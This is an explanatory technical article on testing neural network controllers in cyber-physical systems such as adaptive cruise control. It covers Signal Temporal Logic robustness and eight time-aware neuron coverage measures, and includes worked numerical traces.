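# Testing neural network controllers over time: coverage measures for consecutive executions

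## Why a neural network controller is tested over whole runs

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the software that senses and controls it, such as a car with cruise control, an engine with electronic fuel metering, or a water tank with an automatic valve. Engineers call the physical process the plant and the component that acts on it the controller. The controller used to be a conventional one, such as a model predictive controller, which at each moment forecasts the plant's behavior over a short horizon and picks its action from the forecast. Engineers increasingly use a neural network instead.

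Replacing a conventional controller with a neural network makes the system harder to check. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compared eight systems, each built once with a conventional controller and once with a neural one. The neural versions had on average 25.7% more core functional blocks and 20.5% more connections between blocks. The larger problem, though, is probably that engineers can read and question a conventional controller's design, but can learn almost nothing about how a car will brake by reading the weights that a training algorithm has set.

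So more of the assurance has to come from testing, and someone has to judge how much testing is enough. For ordinary programs, testers have long used coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests has executed. In 2017 researchers applied the idea to neural networks, with neurons in place of statements. Their measures treated each input separately, which suits a network that labels photographs. But a controller runs hundreds of times in a row, and each output helps determine its next input.

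### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed until a slower car appears ahead, then keeps a safe gap behind it. *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a worked example, in which the car with cruise control is the plant and the car ahead is part of the outside world.

The controller executes once per control step. Its input $x(t)$ combines an outside signal $u(t)$, which carries the lead car's speed and position, with the plant's state $y(t)$, which is the following car's own speed and position. From $x(t)$ the controller computes an action $c(t)$, here an acceleration or a deceleration. The rate at which the plant's state changes depends on both $y(t)$ and $c(t)$. The action changes the following car's speed, which changes the gap between the cars, and the controller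 reads the changed state at the next step.

A test case for such a system is therefore a signal. The tester chooses the starting conditions and how the lead car behaves over, say, 50 seconds, and the simulator runs the whole system for that time. This is one run. If the sampling period (the time between two control steps) is 0.1 seconds, the run contains 500 executions of the network. From the second execution onward, the control loop produces the parts of the network's input that the tester did not choose.

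The networks that Lyu and colleagues study are feedforward, meaning that signals pass through them in one direction and nothing is kept for the next execution. Such a network gives the same action for the same reading at step 3 and at step 300. The past affects the present only through the plant, such as through a speed already reached or a gap already lost. A memoryless network can therefore still contribute to a failure that builds up over several seconds.

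Lyu and colleagues study only networks that choose actions. A car may also contain perception networks, such as one that finds the lead car in a camera image, and testers can check those on their own with existing methods.

### Neurons, layers and coverage for single inputs

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small calculation. It takes the outputs of the neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function:

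$$\phi = \sigma\left(b + \sum_j w_j \phi_j\right)$$

Here $\phi_j$ are the outputs of the previous layer, $w_j$ the weights, $b$ the bias and $\sigma$ the activation function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, a neuron with inputs 4 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2 has the sum 2 − 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so its output after ReLU is also 1.2. With inputs of 1 and 4, the sum is −3.3 and the output is 0. Every coverage measure in this family starts from these neuron outputs.

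Controllers tend to be small compared with other modern neural networks. One of the two cruise controllers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments has four hidden layers (layers between input and output) of ten neurons each, and the other has three of fifteen. Over a run of 500 control steps, the 40 hidden neurons in the smaller controller produce 20,000 outputs.

Coverage for neural networks began with image classifiers, malware detectors and networks that map a single camera frame to a steering angle. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, noticed that ordinary code coverage was useless for them. The code of a neural network is a short routine of multiplications and additions, so one randomly chosen input often executed 100% of it. The same input typically activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues proposed to count neurons instead. Their neuron coverage is the share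 of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one input in the test set:

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n : \exists x \in T,\ \phi(x,n) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

(The paper's printed formula has "for all" inputs where this one has "there exists", but the paper's text makes clear that one input is enough.) In the paper's example, a picture of a red car activates five of a network's eight neurons, so coverage is 5/8, or 0.625.

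The measure is based on an analogy with software bugs in branches that no test has executed. Pei and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that mistakes a face for a car whenever a neuron that responds to noses and a neuron that responds to red both have high outputs. Random photographs almost never contain a red nose, so random testing almost never reveals the error. They argue that tests chosen to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated are more likely to reveal it.

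Neuron coverage depends heavily on the chosen threshold, which is an obvious weakness. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured it on the standard test sets of several networks. With the threshold at 0, the small digit recogniser LeNet-1 and the much deeper image classifier ResNet20 both reached 100%. With the threshold at 0.75, the same tests gave 23.81% for LeNet-1 and 13.99% for ResNet20. Usman and colleagues also point out that almost every test exercises almost every neuron, so differences in behaviour come from the size of the outputs, which a single yes-or-no threshold mostly discards.

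Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, offered a family of finer measures, and one of them avoids the threshold altogether. It ranks the neurons of each layer by their outputs on a given input and keeps the $k$ largest. Top-k neuron coverage is the share of all neurons that have been among those $k$ in their layer for at least one test input:

$$\text{TKNCov}(T,k) = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T}\bigcup_{i} \text{top}_k(x,i)\right|}{|N|}$$

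where $\text{top}_k(x,i)$ is the set of neurons with the $k$ largest outputs in layer $i$ on input $x$. Suppose a layer has three neurons with outputs 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. Its top-2 neurons are the first and the last. If all three outputs were a hundred times smaller the answer would be the same, since only the order counts. One consequence is worth keeping in mind for small controllers: every input covers $k$ neurons in every layer, whatever it is. In a network with ten neurons per layer and $k = 3$, a single input already yields 30%.

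Ma and colleagues computed the measure for $k$ of 1, 2 and 3. On LeNet-5, another digit recogniser, the 10,000 standard test images covered 49.3% of the neurons at $k = 1$ and 72.4% at $k = 3$. Adding 10,000 adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to make the network err, raised coverage at $k = 1$ to between 51.9% and 53.7%, depending on the attack. Each enlarged set held twice as many images as the original, which may explain part of this small rise. On the far larger ResNet-50, the ordinary test images covered only 26.8% of the neurons at $k = 1$. They observed that the same subset of neurons in each layer often had the highest outputs, whichever test set they used, and took this subset as a rough outline of the network's main function.

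In both measures, $x$ is a single input. For recurrent networks, which carry information from one execution to the next, Ma and colleagues suggest letting $x$ stand for a whole input sequence. This accounts for memory inside the network but does not include a plant.

### Requirements over time, and a number for how well a run meets them

A classifier's test comes with a label, and the output either matches it or does not. For a run of a cruise control the equivalent of the label is a requirement on the whole course of the gap. Testers usually write such requirements in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time. Its smallest building blocks are inequalities such as "gap ≥ 10". The usual "not", "and" and "or" combine them, and temporal operators attach them to stretches of time. "Always" over an interval, written □, demands that the condition hold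 at every moment of the interval. "Eventually", written ◇, demands that it hold at one moment at least. A third operator, "until", demands that one condition hold up to the moment when another becomes true. The plainest safety requirement for the cruise control is

□[0,T] (gap ≥ 10)

which reads: from the start of the run to its end at time T, the gap is always at least 10 metres.

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how close a run came to failing. A run in which the gap never dropped below 10.1 metres passes, and so does one in which it never dropped below 40. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) replaced the verdict with a measure of how far the signal could move at every moment before the verdict changed. In their example, two signals meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time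 units", one comfortably and the other barely. A little random noise makes the second signal fail.

The distance itself can be awkward to compute, so tools use a recursive recipe that never overstates it. In 2010 Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, set the recipe out for STL. An inequality contributes its margin, which for "gap ≥ 10" is the gap minus 10. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over its interval, and "eventually" the largest. The result is the robustness of the run. A positive number means that the run satisfies the requirement, and a negative one that it violates it. Here are two runs with readings one second apart:

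| Time (s) | Gap in run A (m) | Margin (m) | Gap in run B (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | +15 | 25 | +15 |
| 1 | 18 | +8 | 16 | +6 |
| 2 | 12 | +2 | 8 | −2 |
| 3 | 14 | +4 | 11 | +1 |
| Robustness | | **+2** | | **−2** |

Run A has a robustness of +2 because its worst moment left 2 metres to spare. Run B has a robustness of −2. Its gap was back above 10 metres a second later, but "always" takes the minimum over the run, so later improvement can't raise the robustness. Donzé and Maler also restate a guarantee from Fainekos and Pappas. If every gap reading in run A is off by less than 2 metres, the true run still satisfies the requirement.

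A requirement that forbids every dip may be too strict for a real road, where another driver can cut in. Engineers then nest one temporal operator inside another:

□[0,45] (gap < 10 → ◇[0,5] (gap ≥ 10))

At any moment in the first 45 seconds, if the gap is below 10 metres, it must return to at least 10 metres within 5 seconds. Each moment's value is the largest margin (the gap minus 10 metres) in the 5 seconds that begin there, and the robustness is the smallest of these values. Suppose run B continues with the gap steady at 11 metres. At second 2 the gap is 8 metres, but it reaches 11 within the next 5 seconds, so that moment's value is +1, as is the value of every later moment. Run B, which failed the plain requirement by 2 metres, therefore passes this one with a robustness of +1. If the gap had reached only 9.5 metres in those 5 seconds, the robustness would have been −0.5.

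Lyu and colleagues test a requirement of this form, except that the safe gap grows with speed. It is 12 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed in metres per second, or 40 metres at 20 metres per second. Their engine benchmark has a similar requirement that whenever the ratio of air to fuel strays more than 10% from its reference value, it must return within 1.5 seconds. Such formulas can also specify a recovery that lasts. Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal that, after a trigger, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300.

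### Where tests of single inferences break down

An error in a neural network is usually defined for a single input. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, defines an inference error as a deviation between the network's output and the expected outcome for a given input. Lyu and colleagues give three reasons why this definition does not carry over to a controller: non-modularity, lack of ground truth and temporal decision logic.

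Suppose a car is 25 metres behind a lead car travelling at constant speed and is closing the gap at 8 m/s. If the following car brakes at a steady 4 m/s², it matches the lead car's speed after 2 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 8 metres. The smallest gap is 17 metres, well above the required 10.

Non-modularity means that a tester cannot judge the network apart from the plant. Suppose the network commands exactly that braking, but the car is heavily loaded and delivers only 2 m/s². It now takes 4 seconds to match speeds, and the gap shrinks by 16 metres, leaving the car 9 metres behind the lead car. The network's first reading and first action were the same in both runs, yet one run passes and the other fails. A tester who feeds the network hand-picked pairs of speed and gap may also include some that never occur when this network drives this car, and miss others that do.

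Even at the first step, there is no ground truth for the right action. Braking at 2 m/s² is too little if the car keeps to it, because the gap falls to 9 metres. But if the car brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and at 4 m/s² from then on, the gap never goes below 13.5 metres, which is safe. The same action at the same step can therefore belong to a safe run or an unsafe one. Pei and colleagues met a milder form of this problem, the effort of labelling images by hand. They avoided it by running several networks trained for the same task on the same input and treating disagreement as a sign of error. This works much less well for controllers, because one may brake early and gently and another late and hard, and both may keep the gap. After a single step, the two cars are also in different states, so the networks no longer have a common input on which to disagree. That leaves the requirement on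 the whole system, which Lyu and colleagues use to judge actions indirectly. They count a sequence of actions as wrong if the run that contains it violates the STL formula.

The term "temporal decision logic" refers to the fact that the fault lies in a sequence of actions. In the earlier example, the car can brake at 4 m/s² and the sampling period is 0.1 seconds. If the network fails to brake for the first few control steps, each missed step reduces the smallest gap by 0.8 metres, from 17 metres to 16.2 after the first. After eight missed steps the smallest gap is 10.6 metres, and the run still passes. After nine it is 9.8 metres, which is below the 10-metre limit, and the run fails. Braking at any one of the nine steps would have let the run pass, so no single step can be singled out as the fault. A test that examined each step separately would have to flag all nine or none, and if it flagged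 every step without braking, it would also fail the safe run with eight missed steps. In the failing run that Lyu and colleagues describe, the gap falls below 10 metres at a time τ, and they look for the cause in the whole interval before τ, during which the controller did not slow the car enough.

The single-input measures remain valid for their original purpose, and a tester can also pool the readings from all the runs and compute neuron coverage over them. But pooling discards the order of the readings. A neuron whose output rises above the threshold for one step in fifty counts the same as one whose output stays above it for five seconds, even though in a braking manoeuvre that difference can determine whether the vehicle jerks briefly or stops.

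### What robustness leaves out

Robustness already handles time well. It is computed over the whole run and needs no label for any single step. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, by Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, gives an algorithm for computing it whose running time grows only linearly with the size of the signal. Robustness can also guide a search for failures, a practice called falsification, in which a search method varies the lead car's behaviour to lower the robustness until it turns negative. A tester might reasonably wonder what looking at neurons would add.

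Robustness reduces a run to a single number, which leaves out a lot even about the output. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must become positive at some moment within an interval. The first is positive for most of the interval, the second has one short spike, and the third turns positive just before the deadline. All three peak at the same height and so have the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the third one fail. Donzé and Maler propose a separate measure of robustness in time to distinguish such cases. They also note that monitoring checks individual behaviours, but not whether those behaviours cover the states that the system can reach.

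The larger omission is that robustness values don't measure what happens inside the controller. Suppose that in 200 runs the lead car holds a steady speed 25 metres ahead. Every run scores +15 on the plain requirement, and the neuron outputs hardly change during the run. The results look excellent, but they contain no evidence about how the network responds when the lead car brakes hard, and the tester can't see that gap from the robustness values. A search that drives robustness down can also miss behaviour. It may keep returning to one kind of near miss because robustness is lowest there, leaving the network's other patterns of response untested.

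*FalsifAI* (2023) starts from this gap. It argues that robustness relates only to the system's output and gives no way to tell whether the tests have sufficiently explored the network's internal behaviour over many consecutive executions. It proposes eight coverage measures computed from the neuron outputs of a whole run, including top-k coverage in an instant and a timed form. The hope is that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes the tests more likely to uncover errors. Guo and colleagues find this idea throughout coverage-guided testing but call it an assumption, and they list the link between coverage and the actual aims of testing among the field's open problems.

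## Computing the eight coverage measures from a recorded run

All eight measures use the same table of neuron outputs recorded during a run, with one row per neuron and one column per control step. Most of the arithmetic is counting how many steps in a row some condition holds.

### What to record

Lyu and colleagues fill the table while the simulator runs, recording each hidden neuron's output after the activation function. The control action has no row because it is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs and does not count as a neuron. One run of their smaller cruise controller produces 20,000 outputs, which take up about 160 kilobytes at eight bytes each. This is small enough to keep the table from every run, so a tester can later recompute the coverage with a different threshold or a longer window without repeating the simulation.

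The neuron outputs of a feedforward network depend only on the present input, so they don't have to be recorded during the run. A log of the inputs and a copy of the network are enough to compute every cell of the table afterwards. This helps with runs on a real vehicle, whose software may log the controller's inputs but not its neuron outputs. The copy must have the same weights and input scaling as the network in the vehicle, or the table will describe a different controller.

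Each column has to represent one control step. Lyu and colleagues' benchmarks run in Simulink, a widely used simulator for control systems, and such simulators often advance the plant in smaller steps than the controller's. If the log has one column per simulator step, it then repeats each neuron output several times. A neuron whose output rises at every control step appears constant between rises, so the two monotonic measures, which require an unbroken rise or fall, will never count it.

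### Four measures, then eight

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues presented the first four measures in 2021 in a two-minute conference talk, *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*. They had tried the measures on an adaptive cruise control and called the experiments preliminary. The same six researchers extended the set to eight in *FalsifAI*, which a journal published online in July 2022 and in print in April 2023, so later work dates it to either 2022 or 2023.

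Both papers sort the measures by three kinds of behaviour: a neuron is active at some moment, a neuron stays active for a given duration, or a neuron's output changes over time. In 2025 Lyu and colleagues adapted all eight for a different purpose, tracing failures back to neurons, and wrote each one as a condition on a single neuron. The definitions below follow theirs. The names changed along the way:

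| Measure | Abbreviation in *FalsifAI* | Abbreviation in Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instant neuron | NCov | INA |
| Instant top-k | TKCov | ITK |
| Timed neuron | TNCov | PNA |
| Timed top-k | TTKCov | PTK |
| Positive differential | PDCov | PD |
| Negative differential | NDCov | ND |
| Monotonic increase | MICov | MI |
| Monotonic decrease | MDCov | MD |

The P in PNA and PTK stands for "persistent", Lyu and colleagues' word for timed, while the P in PD stands for "positive". The public code for *FalsifAI* has one file per measure and uses a third set of abbreviations, including TKC and TTK for the two top-k measures.

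In their survey, Guo and colleagues classify all eight as measures that need no training data and that suit networks with numerical outputs as well as classifiers. Both properties matter to an assessor, because a supplier may not hand over its training data and a controller that outputs an acceleration has no classes. Some other measures would be unusable for one of these reasons. One of Ma and colleagues' measures divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections, and another in the survey relies on finding neurons that respond strongly to inputs of one class.

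### The eight conditions

Each measure combines a condition, which a neuron either meets or fails to meet in a given run, with a counting rule common to all eight. A neuron counts as covered if it meets the condition in at least one run of the test suite, and coverage is the number of covered neurons divided by the number of all neurons:

$$\text{Cov}(S) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists\, r \in S,\ \Theta(n,r)\}|}{|N|}$$

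$S$ is the test suite, $r$ is a run in it, $N$ is the set of neurons and $\Theta(n,r)$ is the condition. In the conditions, $\phi_n(t)$ is the output of neuron $n$ at time $t$ of a run that lasts from 0 to $T$. The formulas treat time as continuous, but a controller produces outputs only at its control steps, so in practice $t$ runs over those steps.

**Instant neuron coverage** requires the output to exceed a threshold $h$ at one control step or more:

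$$\exists t \in [0,T]:\ \phi_n(t) > h$$

**Instant top-k coverage** requires the neuron to be among the $k$ neurons with the largest outputs in its own layer at one control step or more:

$$\exists t \in [0,T]:\ n \in \text{top}_k(t)$$

Neither of these measures is really new. Pooling the readings from every step of every run and applying Pei and colleagues' neuron coverage and Ma and colleagues' top-k neuron coverage gives the same two percentages.

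Both top-k measures need a rule for ties, which are common in ReLU layers because many neurons output exactly 0. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on prioritizing test inputs, counts a neuron as covered if its output is at least as large as the $k$th largest value in its layer. Suppose $k = 3$ and a layer has ten ReLU neurons, one with an output of 2.1 and nine with an output of 0. The third largest value is 0, so a single control step covers all ten neurons. If the software instead sorts the outputs and keeps the first three, two of the neurons that output 0 are covered only because of their position in the list. Neither result reflects how the network behaves. Also requiring a positive output would avoid both problems, although fewer than $k$ neurons may then qualify at a step. The coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the tester used.

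**Timed neuron coverage** requires the output to stay above the threshold for a whole window of length $\Delta$:

$$\exists t \in [0,T-\Delta]\ \ \forall t' \in [t,t+\Delta]:\ \phi_n(t') > h$$

**Timed top-k coverage** does the same for rank:

$$\exists t \in [0,T-\Delta]\ \ \forall t' \in [t,t+\Delta]:\ n \in \text{top}_k(t')$$

The window includes both endpoints, so it contains $\Delta/p + 1$ samples if $\Delta$ is a multiple of the sampling period $p$. A window of 1 second contains three samples when the controller runs every 0.5 seconds and eleven when it runs every 0.1 seconds. To compute either timed measure, a tester gives each neuron a counter that goes up by one at each step where the condition holds and resets to 0 otherwise. The neuron is covered once its counter reaches the number of samples in a window.

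Paraphrases of these formulas can easily lose the words "for all". Guo and colleagues, for example, describe timed top-$k$ coverage as the share of neurons that appear in the top $k$ across multiple timestamps. That description could also include neurons that repeatedly leave the top $k$ and return, but under Lyu and colleagues' formula, a single step outside the top $k$ resets the count.

**Positive differential coverage** requires a large enough rise within a window. In the plain words of Lyu (2023), in *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a neuron is covered if its output increases by more than a threshold within an interval. As a formula, with $d$ for the required change:

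$$\exists t \in [0,T-\Delta]\ \ \exists t_1 < t_2 \in [t,t+\Delta]:\ \phi_n(t_2) - \phi_n(t_1) > d$$

**Negative differential coverage** requires a fall of more than $d$, so the last part becomes $\phi_n(t_1) - \phi_n(t_2) > d$. The change can happen between two neighbouring steps or more gradually, as long as it exceeds $d$ within $\Delta$. Only the values at $t_1$ and $t_2$ matter, not those in between. Lyu and colleagues use $h$ for both this threshold and the level threshold, but a tester can set the two separately because a level and a change are different quantities.

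**Monotonic increase coverage** requires the output to rise at every step of a window, by any amount. Lyu and colleagues print the condition on the window as

$$\forall t_1,t_2 \in [t,t+\Delta]:\ (t_2-t_1)\cdot\big(\phi_n(t_2)-\phi_n(t_1)\big) > 0$$

The product is positive when the later output is the larger one, whichever of the two instants comes first. Taken literally, though, the formula also applies when $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the same instant. Both factors are then 0, the product is not greater than 0, and no neuron could ever be covered. The two instants have to be distinct, which gives a simpler version:

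$$\exists t \in [0,T-\Delta]\ \ \forall t_1 < t_2 \in [t,t+\Delta]:\ \phi_n(t_2) > \phi_n(t_1)$$

**Monotonic decrease coverage** ends with the condition $\phi_n(t_2) < \phi_n(t_1)$ instead. With this repair, if $\Delta$ is shorter than the sampling period, a window holds one sample and no pair of distinct instants, so a condition on "all pairs" holds trivially and both monotonic measures are 100%. Software should reject windows with fewer than two samples. Because the inequality is strict, a ReLU neuron that stays at 0 counts as neither rising nor falling.

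Lyu and colleagues cut a failing run off where the violation starts, but for coverage the whole run counts.

They also suggest that a neuron that stays active may correspond to a control action held constant, such as steady braking, and that a neuron whose output changes quickly may correspond to an action applied only briefly. They say "possibly" in both cases and call all eight conditions proxies for a neuron's involvement. That caution seems right, because the conditions refer only to neuron outputs, not to the control action.

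### A worked trace

Consider one layer with four neurons, recorded every 0.5 seconds for 2.5 seconds:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Top 2 | A, C | A, C | A, B | A, B | B, C | B, C |

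Neuron A's activation starts high and falls while B's rises, C's goes up and down, and D's hardly changes. This example uses a threshold of 0.5, $k = 2$, $\Delta = 1$ second (three samples), and a required change of more than 0.3.

| Measure | Covered neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Instant neuron | A, B, C | 75% |
| Timed neuron | A, B | 50% |
| Instant top-2 | A, B, C | 75% |
| Timed top-2 | A, B | 50% |
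| Positive differential | B, C | 50% |
| Negative differential | A, C | 50% |
| Monotonic increase | B | 25% |
| Monotonic decrease | A, C | 50% |

Neuron C exceeds 0.5 at samples 2 and 5, so it is covered for instant neuron coverage, but it never exceeds 0.5 at two consecutive samples. It is in the top two at four of the six samples, as often as A and B, but those four samples form two separate pairs, and the timed measure requires three in a row. A tester who read "across multiple timestamps" loosely and counted C would report 75% for timed top-2 coverage instead of 50%.

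C also rises by 0.4 between samples 4 and 5, which is enough for the positive differential measure. This rise does not count as a monotonic increase, because C falls just before and just after it. Between samples 2 and 3, C drops from 0.6 to 0.3, but the change must be more than 0.3. C reaches 0.2 one sample later, still inside the same window, and the total fall of 0.4 is enough for the negative differential measure. C falls at each step across these three samples, so it also satisfies the monotonic decrease measure.

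B rises by 0.8 over the run, but by only 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 over the four possible windows. With a required change of 0.5, the positive differential measure would not count B, even though B has the largest rise in the layer.

### The same outputs in a different order

Now rearrange the columns so that the samples come in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
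| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Top 2 | A, C | A, B | B, C | A, C | A, B | B, C |

The network has produced the same six sets of outputs as before. Any measure that treats each execution separately must give the same answer for both orders, and the two instant measures do. The timed ones don't:

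| Measure | Original order | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Instant neuron | 75% (A, B, C) | 75% (A, B, C) |
| Timed neuron | 50% (A, B) | 0% |
| Instant top-2 | 75% (A, B, C) | 75% (A, B, C) |
| Timed top-2 | 50% (A, B) | 0% |
| Positive differential | 50% (B, C) | 50% (A, B) |
| Negative differential | 50% (A, C) | 75% (A, B, C) |
| Monotonic increase | 25% (B) | 25% (B) |
| Monotonic decrease | 50% (A, C) | 25% (A) |

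In the new order, A, B and C each drop out of the top two after at most two steps, so timed top-2 coverage falls from 50% to 0%, while instant coverage is the same for both traces. For a car, the first trace might come from a controller that moves smoothly from cruising to braking, and the second from one that keeps switching between the two.

Positive differential coverage is 50% in both orders, but the covered neurons differ. A only falls in the original order, but rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the new one, so it is now covered. C was covered in the original order, but its largest rise is now exactly 0.3, so it no longer qualifies. A tester who kept only the percentages would miss this change, so it is worth storing which neurons each run covers as well as how many.

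### How the measures relate to one another

Some of the measures constrain others. These constraints follow from the definitions alone, so they hold for any network and test suite. An assessor can use them to check a supplier's figures without rerunning anything.

Timed coverage cannot exceed instant coverage with the same threshold or the same $k$, because a neuron that stays above $h$ or in the top $k$ throughout a window also meets that condition at the window's first step. If a report shows 60% timed and 55% instant top-3 coverage for one test suite, it contains a mistake or the two figures come from different settings. The difference between timed and instant coverage comes from neurons that the run activated but never held active for a full window. In the worked trace, the only such neuron is C.

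A longer window $\Delta$ is stricter for the timed and monotonic measures, because more steps have to satisfy the condition, but more lenient for the differential measures, because a change has more time to build up. In the original trace, lengthening $\Delta$ from 1 second to 1.5 seconds lowers timed neuron coverage from 50% to 25%, since B stays above 0.5 for only three samples. Lengthening it from 0.5 seconds to 1 second raises positive differential coverage from 25% to 50%, since B needs a full second to gain 0.4.

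After the first control step of the first run, instant top-k coverage already equals $k$ divided by the layer size. One of Lyu and colleagues' water tank controllers has three layers of five neurons, so with $k = 3$ any test gives it at least 60%. A controller with fifteen neurons in each layer starts at 20%, so comparing their top-3 coverage directly would be a mistake.

Timed top-k coverage has no such guarantee, as the 0% above shows, but an uneventful run usually brings it to the same starting value as instant coverage. When the plant is in a steady state, the neuron outputs barely change, so the same neurons stay in the top k of their layers for seconds at a time. If the ranking never changes in the 200 runs behind a steady lead car described earlier, a controller with ten neurons per layer gets 30% for both instant and timed top-3 coverage. Only coverage above that value reflects variety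 in the runs.

The differential measures depend on the activation function. Suppose that outputs are never negative, as with ReLU or with the sigmoid function, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. A neuron that rises by more than $d$ must end above $d$, because it started at 0 or higher:

$$\phi_n(t_2) > \phi_n(t_1) + d \geq d$$

So positive differential coverage with required change $d$ cannot exceed instant neuron coverage with threshold $d$. The same argument works for a fall, except that the neuron is above $d$ at the start. The argument fails for the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A neuron that goes from −0.6 to −0.1 rises by 0.5, which meets a required change of 0.3, but its output never reaches a threshold of 0.3. The argument also needs the two thresholds to be equal. In the worked trace, the required change is 0.3 and the instant threshold is 0.5, so a neuron that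 went from 0 to 0.4 would be covered for the differential measure but not for the instant one.

Unless the required change is 0, meeting a monotonic measure does not imply meeting a differential one, or vice versa. C's jump from 0.2 to 0.6 is large but not part of a steady rise. A neuron that goes 0.100, 0.101, 0.102 rises steadily but barely changes. The monotonic measures have no minimum size, which is probably their weakest point, because a tiny drift while the plant settles can count in full. They can also miss a rise that looks steady on a plot. With eleven samples in a window, the output has to rise ten times in a row, and a little sensor noise can interrupt the sequence.

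The threshold measures and the top-k measures are likewise independent. At sample 1 of the trace, C is second in its layer even though its output of 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If a third neuron in the same layer as A and B had an output of 0.6 while A and B had outputs of 0.9 and 0.8, it would pass the threshold without being in the top two. In the worked trace, the same three neurons happen to count as covered under both instant neuron coverage and instant top-2 coverage.

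### From one run to a test suite

The set of neurons a suite covers is the union of the sets covered by its runs, so adding a run can raise coverage but never lower it. Adding or averaging the runs' percentages does not give the suite's coverage. Two runs that cover 50% each can together cover anything from 50%, if they cover the same neurons, to 100%, if they have none in common. A tester who has kept the set of covered neurons from each run can combine them at any time.

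A window must lie entirely inside one run. In the formulas it starts no later than $T - \Delta$, so it ends by time $T$. The rule sounds pedantic, but breaking it takes only one careless step, joining the logs of several runs end to end before computing. Suppose a tester executes the original trace twice and joins the two logs. The second run is identical to the first and should add nothing. At the seam, however, A appears to leap from 0.1 to 0.9 and B to plunge from 0.9 to 0.1. C appears to climb through 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and because it is in the top two at both the end and the start of the trace, it now seems to stay there for four samples. As a result four figures go up:

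| Measure | Correct | With joined logs |
|---|---|---|
| Timed top-2 | 50% | 75% |
| Positive differential | 50% | 75% |
| Negative differential | 50% | 75% |
| Monotonic increase | 25% | 50% |

None of these events happened in either run. The two instant measures cannot go wrong in this way, because they have no windows.

If the simulator stops at a collision after 0.8 seconds, the run contains no complete 1-second window. It can still add to instant coverage, but it adds nothing to the other six measures, regardless of how the neurons behaved.

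The conditions also include the beginning of each run, which a requirement may leave out. For example, one of Lyu and colleagues' engine requirements applies only from the tenth second on, but a neuron that is active only while the engine settles would still count as covered. Counting the early actions is defensible because they influence the later state, to which the requirement does apply. A tester who would rather leave them out can delete those columns from every table, as long as they mention it when reporting the results.

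### Differences that none of the eight measures can show

All eight conditions concern one neuron at a time. The top-k measures compare a neuron with the rest of its layer, but only within a single step. The eight measures therefore do not capture the order in which different neurons become active, which matters a great deal in control.

Suppose one neuron in a controller has a high output whenever the car brakes, and another whenever it accelerates. In one run, the car brakes for 2 seconds, cruises, and then accelerates for 2 seconds. In another, it accelerates first and brakes afterwards. If each neuron's output rises, holds and falls in the same way in both runs, only at a different time, and the outputs of the other neurons in the layer stay low, then all eight measures cover the same neurons in both runs. Adding the second run to a test suite that already contains the first therefore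 doesn't increase the measured coverage. But behind a slower car, the second run is the dangerous one, because the car closes the gap before it starts to brake.

Even for a single neuron, the measures capture only limited information about the order of samples. Reversing the original trace, so that it runs from sample 6 to sample 1, does not change which neurons the two instant and two timed measures cover. The differential and monotonic measures for rises simply swap results with their counterparts for falls.

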